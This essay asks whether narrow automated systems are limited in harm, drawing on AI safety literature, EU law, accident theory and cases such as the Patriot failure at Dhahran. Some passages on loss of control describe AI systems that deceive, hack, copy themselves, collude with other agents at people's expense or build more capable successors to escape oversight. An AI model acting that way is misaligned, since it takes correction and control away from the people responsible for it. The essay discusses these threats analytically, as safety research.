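# Does narrow scope limit the harm an automated system can do? Evidence from disasters in specialized automation

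## What a narrow system is, and what it would mean for narrowness to limit harm

A narrow system is a machine or program that does one kind of task, however well it does it. Chess engines, spam filters, autopilots and the software that sends a stockbroker's orders to an exchange are all narrow. Narrow systems are usually contrasted with general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specializing in one function or domain.

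Many people who worry about general-purpose AI would prefer greater use of narrow systems instead. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should stop the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that engineers should build controllable tools instead. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, recommends that public agencies choose a narrow tool wherever one would solve the problem and they have the data and expertise to build it.

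People use "narrow" for several different properties and "safe" for several others, so it is easy to argue that one pair of these properties is linked and then conclude that a different pair is. The idea that a system with one job can do only limited damage is part of the appeal of narrow systems, and it may be partly right.

### Ability, permission and effect

A system is narrow in ability when it can do few things. Most definitions of narrow AI use this sense of the word. According to Aguirre, developers train a narrow AI for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain it before it can do a new one. Its scope and behavior are predictable even when its results are not. For example, a top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but all it does is play chess. The opposite property is generality, the range of different tasks a system can do. Generality comes in degrees,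 and specialists disagree about which systems count as narrow. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow. Bengio and colleagues classify a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because users can adapt such models to a variety of related problems.

A system is narrow in permission when its owner lets it do few things, regardless of what it is capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the oil company ExxonMobil, scores capability and permission separately for AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions toward a goal. One five-step scale rates what an agent is technically capable of. The other rates how much independence the company allows it, from running a single task on request to working within broad policies without step-by-step supervision.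 The worked example is a data-engineering agent that the company deliberately allows less independence than it could handle. A domain-limited agent is an AI agent that its training, instructions, tools or permissions confine to one area of work. It may be narrow in permission only, with an underlying model that could do much more.

A system is narrow in effect when it changes little in the world, counting all the consequences of its actions and not just the first. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) comes close to measuring this. It rates agents from 0 to 5 on several scales, with generality separate from "efficacy", which combines an agent's power over its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. An agent inside a simulation scores low on efficacy, and one that moves physical objects with no human in between scores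 high.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The car does fewer kinds of things than either chatbot, yet it ranks above both on efficacy. These rankings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgments of four fairly old systems, not measurements. Still, ranking the car higher seems reasonable, since it is a two-ton vehicle moving in traffic. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility might need to be added to the score. The score also describes only the place where an agent acts, not the places its effects may reach afterwards.

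### A program that opens and closes a dam gate

A program that can only open and close one gate in a dam is about as narrow as a program can be, in both ability and permission. It might read the height of the reservoir from a float, open the gate when the water is above an upper mark, and close it when the water drops below a lower mark. It would have no network connection and control no other machine.

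Suppose there is a campsite on the riverbank two kilometers below the dam, and one night the float jams at the top of its travel. The reading now always shows a full reservoir, so the program opens the gate and leaves it open. The program has stayed within its permissions and its code has run as written, but the water hits campers who have never heard of it. If the float instead jams low, the gate stays shut during a flood and the reservoir rises until water pours over the top of the dam, which may fail. The damage after that depends on what else people have built along the river, such as a road bridge, a second dam, or a factory that draws its cooling water there.

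A program that controls the gate of a large dam can do much more harm than the same program on a farm pond that drains into a ditch, where the worst it can do is soak a field. The code and permissions are identical, but the possible harm depends on how much water is behind the gate and who lives downstream, and neither is recorded in the program. A system with wide abilities can also have little effect, as when a language model that writes poems, software and legal letters sends its words only to a screen in an empty room.

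*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a chemical plant. An AI controller there can correctly be said to control a software signal, an electrical output, a valve, the flow of fluid through the valve, or a reaction further down the pipe. Each has its own consequences, and an analyst who examines only one can miss the others. Worst-case estimates for a single component can vary for the same reason. For a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, one analyst might expect a failure to lose a day's production, because a backup will take over. Another might assume that the backup fails too and expect to lose the reactor core. A more pessimistic analyst might assume that the containment also fails and include harm to the millions of people who live nearby.

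### Autonomy, authority, alignment and loss of control

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each step. People often confuse it with ability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision. Its running example is an imaginary agent whose model, tools and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same across five versions. The versions differ in how involved the user is, from operating the agent to just watching it. Similarly, if an engineer had to confirm each opening, the dam program would have less autonomy but the same abilities.

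Authority is what a system's outputs can bring about without further approval, such as placing orders on an exchange, moving an aircraft's control surfaces, or raising debts against a citizen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The two might make identical forecasts but differ in authority. A smoke alarm has complete autonomy but hardly any authority, since all it can do is make a noise. If it were wired to cut the power to a factory, its authority would grow but its autonomy would not change. A system's influence can exceed its formal authority. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent that only gives advice can still degrade the decisions of the people it advises.

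Alignment means getting a system to do what its designers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Aguirre points out that much depends on whose intentions count, those of the user or those of society at large. The dam program is a simple case of misalignment, because it follows its rule perfectly and still causes a flood that nobody who wrote the rule wanted.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Some definitions are more restrictive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition from Bengio and colleagues, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition suits planning for catastrophes, but it can't help us decide whether a narrow system could escape control, because it excludes narrow systems from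 the start. The plainer definition leaves that question open, but it is ambiguous about what counts as being unable to stop a system. A system may resist or evade the people who oversee it, which takes considerable ability, or it may act too fast for anyone to stop it in time. Whether the second case counts as loss of control is arguable, since people do eventually stop the system.

### Three claims in one

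With these terms in hand, the belief that narrow systems are safe comes apart into three claims.

One reason narrowness might limit harm is that narrow systems are easier to specify and check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* attributes this to their bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs, and to the existing literature on the domain, which developers can learn from. This seems plausible for the dam program, which a careful engineer could test in an afternoon. Whether it holds in general depends on how often the builders of single-purpose systems got the design right, and how often they caught the mistake when they didn't.

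Another claim is that narrow systems cannot escape human control. In its method for sorting legal instruments, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats loss of control as a risk inherent to advanced general-purpose abilities and not to narrow systems. Its definition of loss of control covers systems that resist oversight or improve themselves, and also systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down. The reasoning looks sound for resistance, since a program with two commands cannot hide, argue or copy itself. It is less clear for interruption, which depends at least as much on how much time people have and whether they have a working off switch as on how intelligent the system is.

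The most important claim here is that narrow systems can do only limited damage. In a careful version of it, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that highly specialized agents may pose significant challenges within their own domains but are unlikely to generate systemic effects across multiple sectors. Their claim covers how far harm spreads but not how large it is, since a disaster confined to aviation can still kill hundreds of people. Williams and Yampolskiy go further at the start of their paper, claiming that with the technology of 2021, AI can do harm only with the power that people put directly in its control. Their own reactor example shows that it is hard to determine how much power that is.

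An even stronger claim is that narrowness sets a ceiling on the total damage a system can do, even when it behaves as badly as its permissions allow. A good record in ordinary use cannot establish such a ceiling, because a few of the countless narrow programs that have never hurt anyone might still be able to do enormous damage.

Evidence can support one of these claims and refute another. The dam program is easy to check, provided somebody thinks of the jammed float, and an engineer can stop it by cutting the power to the gate's motor, but it can still flood the valley. Accepting that a narrow system is easy to check and to stop therefore doesn't justify assuming that the damage it can do is limited, though some people might well assume it.

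### Why old automation counts as evidence

Single-purpose automation has a long accident record, most of it from systems that involve no machine learning at all.

- In share trading, a faulty order router nearly destroyed the American broker Knight Capital in 2012.
- Automated trading also played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within one afternoon.
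- In aviation, an automatic flight-control function called MCAS contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.
- In medicine, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.
- In cloud computing, a fault in the automation that maintains one database service's internet addresses at Amazon Web Services disrupted a large part of the web in October 2025.
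- In electricity, protective devices that each do one thing, such as disconnecting a line or a generator, have carried local failures across whole grids.
- In public administration, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

Disasters caused by ordinary software can be evidence about narrow AI because Aguirre defines narrow AI by its likeness to ordinary software, in predictability and in range of operation. The two still differ, since an ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote, whereas a modern AI system, as Bengio and colleagues explain, learns from data how to accomplish its tasks. But if that likeness is what makes narrow AI safe, the accident record of ordinary software is the right evidence to examine. Systems such as order routers are also indisputably narrow in ability, whereas a defender of narrowness can always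 reply that a specialist built on a language model was never really narrow. If narrowness alone limited harm, it should have limited the harm these systems did.

Williams and Yampolskiy also apply theories of industrial accidents to AI, and one of their examples falls somewhere between industrial machinery and AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use adaptive controllers, single-purpose systems that learn in a limited way by adjusting their model of the plant while they run it. Some ran steadily for a long time, burst into oscillation, and then settled down again. During the quiet periods, the incoming signal held too little information for the controller to determine the coefficients in its model, so the coefficients drifted until the controller made the plant oscillate. The oscillation then supplied the missing information, and the controller recovered. Designers could not predict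 this because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant.

Past disasters in specialized automation could understate or overstate the danger from AI agents, because a trading router differs from an agent built on a language model. The router cannot read an instruction, form a plan or notice that something looks wrong, while the agent can do all of that at least some of the time. The agent might see losses mounting and stop, where the router would carry on. The agent might also reach its goal in a way its builders never thought to forbid. Aguirre warns that the scope, behavior and results of general-purpose AI can all be unpredictable, and a domain-limited agent may well have a general-purpose model inside it.

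## The case that narrow systems are safer

Most people who argue for narrow systems do so because they fear losing control of general ones. They make a good case that society can get most of the benefits of AI from systems that don't pose this risk. They say much less about how much damage a narrow system could do while its owners fully control it.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's version of the argument starts from a diagram of three overlapping circles representing autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the region where all three overlap, at or above the level of the most capable humans. In this argument, the combination makes people so effective that a machine with all three properties could replace them wholesale, while a system with only one or two could not.

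*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, sorts AI systems by how many of three properties they have: autonomy, generality and high capability. The least problematic systems have only one. An auction bidding bot acts alone but is neither general nor especially capable. A small language model can discuss any topic, but it isn't very capable and takes no actions by itself. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties have more uses and carry more risk, and Aguirre expects that managing them will take major efforts. Only systems with all three would be off limits. Their developers would also be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if they had been careful, while developers of more limited systems would get some legal protection.

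The bidding bot is an odd choice for the harmless end of the scale, because it closely resembles the programs that trade shares. A bot that might overpay for a secondhand camera could do far more damage with a pension fund's money, but none of the diagram's circles represents authority, so it puts both bots in the same place. Aguirre concedes that being a tool does not make a system safe, only not inherently unsafe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Chainsaws injure plenty of people, but unlike a tiger, a chainsaw has no drives of its own that could lead it to attack its owner.

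The diagram gives sensible answers about control. A robotic lawn mower works unattended, but it has little generality or intelligence, and its owner can easily keep it under control. A future self-driving car that drove better than any human would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but the risk of losing control of it would still be negligible because it could only drive. This judgment covers only loss of control, however. The car could still run people over, and a bad software update could put the same fault into every car in a fleet overnight.

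### Why a specialist would stay under control

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of why narrowness should help with control. It describes agency as having three parts: affordances, the actions open to a system; goal-directedness, its tendency to prefer some outcomes to others; and intelligence, its knowledge and ability to reason with it. An AI system needs all three to pose the dangers the paper describes, so removing any one of them should prevent most kinds of loss of control.

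Narrowness limits the intelligence pillar. Developers can train a system on a limited dataset for one task, or distill a specialist from a generalist model by training a new model to reproduce part of what the larger one does. They can then also limit the system's affordances, so that it can only drive a car or only operate a laboratory robot.

Narrow scope should keep an AI system from escaping human control because escape takes a broad range of skills. A system that set out to evade its owners would probably have to deceive or persuade people, break into computers, copy itself, and stick to a plan over a long period. Systems that predict protein structures or find tumors in medical images can beat both people and general-purpose models at those tasks, but they are unlikely to have the broad knowledge needed to escape. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a generalist AI without goals of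 its own to write training data for a single domain. Developers would choose a domain that left out skills such as persuasion and hacking, then train a narrow AI on the data. Even if that AI were superhuman at its job, the developers could be confident that it could not escape human control by itself.

How much safety a narrow scope provides depends heavily on the domain. A program that only finds and exploits security holes is as narrow as a chess engine, but it has one of the skills a system would need to escape. Narrow scope protects people only when it leaves out those skills, which it does fairly reliably in most domains but not at all in a few.

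The words "by itself" also matter because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, narrow agents with complementary skills might collude. If two agents could each reach their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, it would be rational for them to do so, even if nobody had programmed them to. A narrow agent might also find a way to create a more capable version of itself. Bengio and colleagues therefore conclude only that people might be able to operate narrow agents safely if the remaining risk of losing control is small enough. They recommend AI with no goals at all as the safest kind.

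*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a system's task can limit it even when its knowledge is broad. Drexler expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services that each perform a task, including one that develops new services. Together they could do everything people expect of AGI, including speeding up AI research, without any single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler's example is a translation service, which might translate better if it had deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. Its job would still end once it had turned one text into another, and training for quality and efficiency would push it to spend all its computation on translating. Such a task gives the system no reason to preserve itself or gather resources, as open-ended goals would.

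Bengio and colleagues would limit what a system knows, while Drexler would limit its purpose. Today's domain-limited agents are closer to Drexler's proposal, since many of them contain a general-purpose model, and experiments can test whether the limit on their task holds. The two works also seem to disagree about collusion. Drexler titles one chapter "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", where an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Both could be right, because Bengio and colleagues worry about agents that try to preserve themselves, and an oracle whose task ends with each answer has much less to gain from colluding.

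### Why a specialist would be easier to check

Yampolskiy, whose 2021 paper with Williams supplied the example of the reactor's cooling controller, now argues for permanently banning general superintelligence and using narrow tools instead. In an interview recorded on September 1, 2026 for the podcast The Great Simplification, he based this argument on testing. Engineers normally make a system safe by anticipating what it might do and testing the edge cases, the unusual situations at the limits of what it must handle. For a tool that schedules flights, they can check that it never books a departure after the date the traveler has to arrive. Nobody can list the edge cases for a system that can do novel physics, because nobody knows what it will invent.

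Drexler adds a reason based on how companies make software. If development is separate from use, the product customers receive stays the same from day to day, and its makers can test it at length before release. A system that keeps modifying itself soon differs from the version they tested.

This is persuasive as a comparison, since a flight scheduler is surely easier to test than an artificial physicist. But the scheduler is a favorable example, because anyone can check its answers against a calendar. Testers can list only the edge cases they imagine, which might not include the dam's jammed float, and a system with one task may still take its inputs from a complicated world. Keep The Future Human acknowledges that superhuman specialists may also have weaknesses in edge cases because they are narrow. Presumably a system that has learned only its task has little to go on when a situation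 falls outside it.

Yampolskiy also says in the interview that complex software is never free of mistakes. He is addressing people who hope to control superintelligence, but the point also applies to autopilots and trading systems. One reply is that a narrow tool doesn't have to be perfect, because its makers can find and fix a mistake and carry on, whereas Yampolskiy thinks a single mistake with a superintelligence could leave no chance to recover. That is a fair reply, but it concerns how well people can recover from a narrow system's failures rather than how well they can check the system.

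Besides narrowness, Aguirre asks that a tool, to the extent that it acts autonomously, come with a guarantee that limits its scope of action. A guarantee means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. The most ambitious kind would be a mathematical proof that a program has some property, for example that a person can always shut it down. In 2025 Aguirre thought such proofs were feasible only for quite short programs and simple properties, and hoped AI would extend them to more complex ones.

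### Why people may not stay with specialists

A narrow system can lack many dangerous abilities and still be almost as useful. An AI system that was brilliant at one branch of biology, but could not hack, manipulate people or plan a military campaign, would be much less dangerous than a general one and perhaps just as likely to find a cancer drug. Narrow systems can also be better at their jobs, just as a good camera takes better pictures than a phone.

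Most people carry a phone rather than ten separate devices because one device that does ten things adequately is cheaper to make and easier to live with. Similar pressures apply to AI. A manufacturer that changes its products every year does not want to buy new robots each time. An office with separate agents for email, scheduling and travel has to get them to work together, and if it does that well, the set may behave much like a single general agent. For some jobs, such as running a company, there may never be enough data to train a specialist from scratch.

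According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI systems are generalists because learning systems benefit from exposure to many domains, since knowledge of one helps with reasoning about another. The cheapest way to build a good specialist may therefore be to take a generalist and restrict it to one domain.

A system that does only one job could still cause a catastrophe if that job were designing viruses, aiming weapons or swinging elections. People who favor narrow systems can accept this, but to argue that narrowness limits harm in general, they also have to say which tasks are acceptable.

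### Narrowness in European law

The European Union's AI Act applies lighter rules to some narrow systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. An annex lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who receives public benefits. Under Article 6(3) as adopted in 2024, a system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. A system can qualify for this exemption by performing only a "narrow procedural task".

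The Act's preamble gives examples of such tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and finding duplicates among many applications. The stated reason is that these tasks are too limited to pose much risk, even in a high-risk setting.

The exemption for narrow procedural tasks in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act reflects the claim that narrow scope limits harm, but it covers a small class of systems, and the word "procedural" restricts it as much as "narrow" does. The article also refers to whether a system materially influences the outcome of decisions, which is close to asking how much authority the system has. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to find duplicate applications. If a clerk checks each match, a mistake wastes a few minutes of the clerk's time. If the program cancels the duplicates itself, its task is just as narrow,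 but a mistake may leave someone unable to pay the rent. The system's provider makes the first judgment about whether the exemption applies.

The Act's list of high-risk uses counts against any broader claim that narrow systems are harmless, because it includes credit-scoring programs, which do only one thing. Lawmakers repeated the point in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which warns that biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools can effectively shut people out of public services.

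The EU AI Act applies the term "systemic risk" only to general-purpose models. It defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of such models, with effects on the European market or on society that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. By this definition, a single-purpose controller for a power grid cannot pose a systemic risk, even if its failure would black out a country, so its exclusion is not evidence that it is safe. The Act covers AI safety components in electricity supply under its high-risk rules instead.

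The Omnibus made the scope of those rules depend more on a system's purpose. Under its preamble, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for convenience or for optimizing performance. A dam-gate program sold to get more electricity out of a reservoir would therefore have no safety function, even if people were camping downstream, although other parts of the Act might still cover it.

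The two halves of the Act also run on different timetables. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research gives the current dates:

- The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2025.
- The rules for the listed high-risk uses will apply from December 2, 2027.
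- The rules for high-risk AI in products that have their own safety laws will apply from August 2, 2028.

The exemption for narrow procedural tasks makes very little difference to its users until December 2027, because the duties it waives do not apply before then.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out a complete argument from narrow scope to limited harm. Put together, what they say suggests one like this:

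1. A system with one task faces a limited range of situations, so its builders can list the ones that matter and test them.
2. Escaping human control takes several skills, such as persuasion, hacking and long-term planning, along with a goal that escape would serve.
3. A system with one task lacks most of those skills, or its task ends too soon to give it such a goal.
4. Therefore people can stop and correct a narrow system.
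5. A system that people can stop and correct can do only limited damage.
6. Therefore a narrow system can do only limited damage.

Step 1 is that narrow systems are easier to check. Steps 2 to 4 concern loss of control, and steps 5 and 6 concern harm. Some of these steps are better supported than others.

| | Easier to check | Stays under control | Limited harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Partly; autonomous tools need guarantees | Yes, if engineers design for it | Only in that the threat is not existential |
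| Bengio and colleagues | Not argued | Yes, for a system acting alone in a well-chosen domain | Not argued |
| Yampolskiy, on The Great Simplification | Yes | Implied | Not argued |
| Drexler | Yes | Yes, for bounded tasks | No; one chapter is about "ample risks" |

Steps 2 and 3 are strong, except in cases of collusion and in the few domains that teach a system how to escape. But they don't fully support step 4, because they show only that a narrow system is unlikely to resist being stopped, and people may still fail to stop it in time. Step 1 may well be true but may not support the conclusion much, because good testing makes failures rarer without making them less harmful.

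The conclusion therefore depends on step 5, which none of the four defends. Aguirre comes closest, saying that society can govern the risks of tools, like those of other powerful technologies, and that these risks do not threaten human civilization. That is a limit of a sort, but it still allows for harm as great as that of any industrial accident in history.

The best defense of step 5 is probably that control limits harm over a series of accidents. After the first disaster, an operator who is still in control can switch the system off, find the fault and repair every other copy, whereas people who had lost control of a superintelligence might get no second chance. This is a good reason to prefer narrow systems. But it doesn't limit the first disaster, which could be as large as the system's connections and authority allow before somebody switches it off.

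## The case that connections and authority decide the damage, and the case that management does

People commonly explain disasters in automated systems in two ways. On the connections view, the harm depends on what people have connected a system to and what it can do there without further approval. On the management view, most of these disasters are failures of engineering and management that a competent organization could have prevented. Neither view treats narrow scope as much of a safeguard, but they lead to different remedies. Someone who holds the connections view would start by removing links and authority, while someone who holds the management view would spend money on testing, repairs and training.

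### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The best-known argument for the connections view comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* summarizes the theory. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators. Engineers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms. These usually handle one failure at a time, but occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way nobody planned for.

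The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by responding as they had been trained to. More than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

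Such surprises are possible in systems with interactive complexity, where parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Chemical plants have a lot of this complexity. A plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can show up far from its cause. Perrow calls systems with very little of it, such as assembly lines, linear. If a machine in the middle of the line stops, everyone can see which stations will run out of parts.

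Tight coupling is a connection between parts with so little slack that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot wait, their order cannot change, and there is only one way to do the job. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take the class if one falls ill, and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

Operators can usually manage a system that is only complex or only tightly coupled. If it is complex but has slack, they have time to work out what is happening. If it is tightly coupled but linear, a failure spreads quickly, but they can see where it is going. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, the failure spreads before they understand it. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, or system accident. Such accidents are rare, but the possibility is inherent in the system, and trying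 harder will not remove it.

More safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Reorganizing the staff may not help either, because an organization can't easily give authority to both the center and the people on the spot. Tight coupling requires fast decisions by someone at the center who can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot, who are the only ones likely to understand an odd combination of small faults.

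Perrow sorted industries by the two properties:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loosely coupled | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, welfare agencies |

He also applies the theory to financial systems and medical equipment.

According to the table, when part of a dam fails, engineers can understand why but may not be able to keep the failure from spreading. The jammed float would be an accident of this kind, so a system doesn't have to be complex to do great harm.

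Perrow's theory also partly supports people who favor narrow systems. He lists "single purpose, segregated controls" as a feature of linear systems. But the controls have to be segregated as well as single-purpose. Many single-purpose controllers that react to one another may be harder to understand than one controller that does all their jobs.

Perrow's best evidence about the size of a disaster comes from the 1984 gas release at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He does not consider it a normal accident, and blames large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because a catastrophe also requires conditions such as the right wind, people living nearby and no warning. When the Teton dam failed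 in the United States, a few hours' warning kept the deaths to a handful. Nobody warned the people below the Vaiont dam in Italy, where Perrow puts the deaths at 3,000.

### Fast machines with literal purposes

Perrow's theory concerns how a system is put together, not what its owners ask it to do. A generation earlier, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), had worried about what people ask machines to do.

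Wiener (1960) pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a fast machine may finish its task before people understand what it is doing. They therefore can't always interfere with a machine they have made, although they tend to assume they can. They need to know when to use an off switch as well as have one. Wiener compared them to patients who have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they can't sense their position.

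Wiener's examples were narrow systems. One was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Another was an imaginary bottle factory that its owner programs for maximum productivity. The factory follows the program, but the owner learns six months too late that production should have stopped, and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time during those six months. The factory could cause this damage even if it was slow by a computer's standards, because the owner's bookkeeping was slower.

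The bottle factory is a specification failure because it does exactly what the owner asked for. Wiener likened such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

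### Estimating how much power people have handed over

Williams and Yampolskiy turned accident theory into a checklist for AI. They claim that AI can do harm only with the power people give it. To measure that power, they suggest taking each thing an AI system can affect and estimating the most damage a hostile person could do by seizing control of it. They treat this estimate as an upper limit and expect accidents to do far less damage, since few failures are malicious.

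The analyst then rates the coupling and complexity around the system. The risk of a system accident is low if the surroundings are linear and loosely coupled, and "catastrophic" if they are complex and tightly coupled. Whether people can step in depends on four further things:

- how long the system's output takes to have an effect
- how much of the system's state the operators can see
- how much attention they pay to it
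- how easily they can correct a problem once they find it.

By this method, a simple system can need elaborate protection. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that robotic welding equipment has several layers of safety measures because it could harm a person, even though its control system is simple.

The paper underestimates the possible harm even for a household gadget. It puts the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at about $200, for toppled furniture or a robot driven down the stairs. Yet a footnote cites a 2015 newspaper story, published six years before the paper, about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. The robot had no more power than the paper assumed, but the estimate didn't account for a person lying within its reach. If experts can miss that risk in a living room, they will probably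 miss more serious ones in a power grid.

### The case against inevitability

Perrow does not think that most disasters are normal accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan to failures of management, which complexity and coupling aided but did not cause. The Fukushima plant's owner eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly.

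Some engineers go further and reject the idea that any accident is inevitable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous. They object that the only remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also replace hazardous materials, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship.

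Another group of researchers studies "high reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. They credit training, a culture of safety and learning from mistakes. Dulac and colleagues reply that these organizations had an easier job than it seems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors that don't interact and kept aircraft well apart. This supports both sides, because good managers made air travel safer by changing the connections.

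*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives the most developed version of the management view for software. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that researchers start too late when they study how people run a system already in service, because many of the decisions that matter come years earlier, when a military orders the software and a contractor designs it. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the concept stage.

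American military software has typically followed the "waterfall" model, in which developers set the requirements first and then design, build and test in sequence. Users try the software only near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because operators get confusing displays and developers don't find out how operators will use the system, so some weaknesses stay hidden. Even when testing reveals a problem, it may be too late and too expensive to fix.

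### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery assigned to defend the air base there never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, explains why.

When the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, a computer predicted where the missile would be next. The system then processed signals only from that patch of sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the target's velocity and on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second since it was last switched on. To use this count in its calculations, the computer converted it into a form with only 24 bits of precision. The converted time was too short by about one ten-millionth of a second for every tenth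 of a second on the clock, so the error kept growing for as long as the computer ran.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, a Scud would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast as the targets they had planned for.

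The Army had known about the fault for two weeks. On February 11, it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The error grew steadily, and the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 percent, so the limit was 20 hours. Army officials didn't calculate this because they assumed that other users weren't running the system for that long. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

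The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud attack. It had been in Saudi Arabia since February 24, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).

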